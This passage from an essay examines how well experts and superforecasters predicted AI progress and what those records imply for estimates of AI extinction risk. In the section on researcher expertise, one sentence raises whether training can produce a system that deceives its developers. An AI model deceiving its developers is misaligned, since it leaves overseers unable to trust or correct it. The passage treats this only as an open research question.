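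Forecasting records test people's judgment more directly. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well AI would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15 and that earlier models had together solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it looked.

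Other forecasts were also too slow. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chances of various scores on three AI tests and the date by which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave what happened a 25% chance, and superforecasters gave it 10%. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

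Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. But forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right.

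Some forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write after he left OpenAI, has AI reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Participants in another survey were about right on AI test scores for 2025, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The writer of the blog Planned Obsolescence found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

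These records count against anyone who dismissed the danger because they thought powerful AI was far away, but they do not show how dangerous powerful AI would be. Suppose a sceptic gives a 50% chance that such AI arrives this century and a 4% chance that it then kills everyone, which puts the risk of extinction at 2%. If fast progress convinces him that it will certainly arrive, his estimate rises only to 4%. A colleague who also started at 50%, but thinks such AI would kill everyone 52% of the time, goes from 26% to 52% when she becomes certain too. They now agree about when powerful AI will arrive, but the gap between their extinction estimates has grown from 24 percentage points to 48.

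The 2022 tournament supports this caution. By the time the institute reported, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Participants who did well on those questions held much the same range of views on existential risk as those who did badly, with all correlations close to zero. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress, but the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

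Waiting to see what happens won't easily settle the matter either. No one would be left to compare the estimates if humanity went extinct. If humanity survives the century, that will only slightly favor an estimate of a 2% chance of extinction over one of 26%. An observer who had thought the two equally plausible would still give the higher one a 43% chance of having been right.

AI systems have no colleagues to impress, but their forecasts may not show which view of extinction risk is right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that these systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, they did significantly worse. Estimates of extinction risk depend on many such conditions. The systems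 also learned from human writing, which would include anything people wrote to please an audience.

### Whether AI researchers are experts on the risk

O'Donovan and colleagues question the assumption behind all this, that researchers' beliefs about extinction are worth uncovering. They object to surveys that treat AI researchers as having "privileged access" to truths about the future, since people don't learn how society will use a technology by building it. They also cite a finding from sociology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. They see the wide range of worries in their own survey as support for this finding, although 4,000 people with different worries could each be quite certain of their own.

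The objection is stronger for some parts of the question than for others. A historian or a diplomat may know more than a programmer about whether companies would slow down after an accident or whether governments would cooperate. But whether training can produce a system that deceives its developers is a technical question, and AI researchers have studied the systems involved. Even on technical questions, their record is mixed, as their forecast about mathematics shows.

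Forecasting skill does not settle which view is right either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on the danger. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The worried group could claim to know more about AI and the sceptics to be better at forecasting, but there is no record of predictions about extinction to show which matters more.

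If researchers have no special insight into such outcomes, their calm is no better evidence than their alarm. By the same argument, the small share of UCL respondents who worried most about existential risk is weak evidence about the size of the risk. It may better reflect what researchers expect from the technology. Respondents who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).
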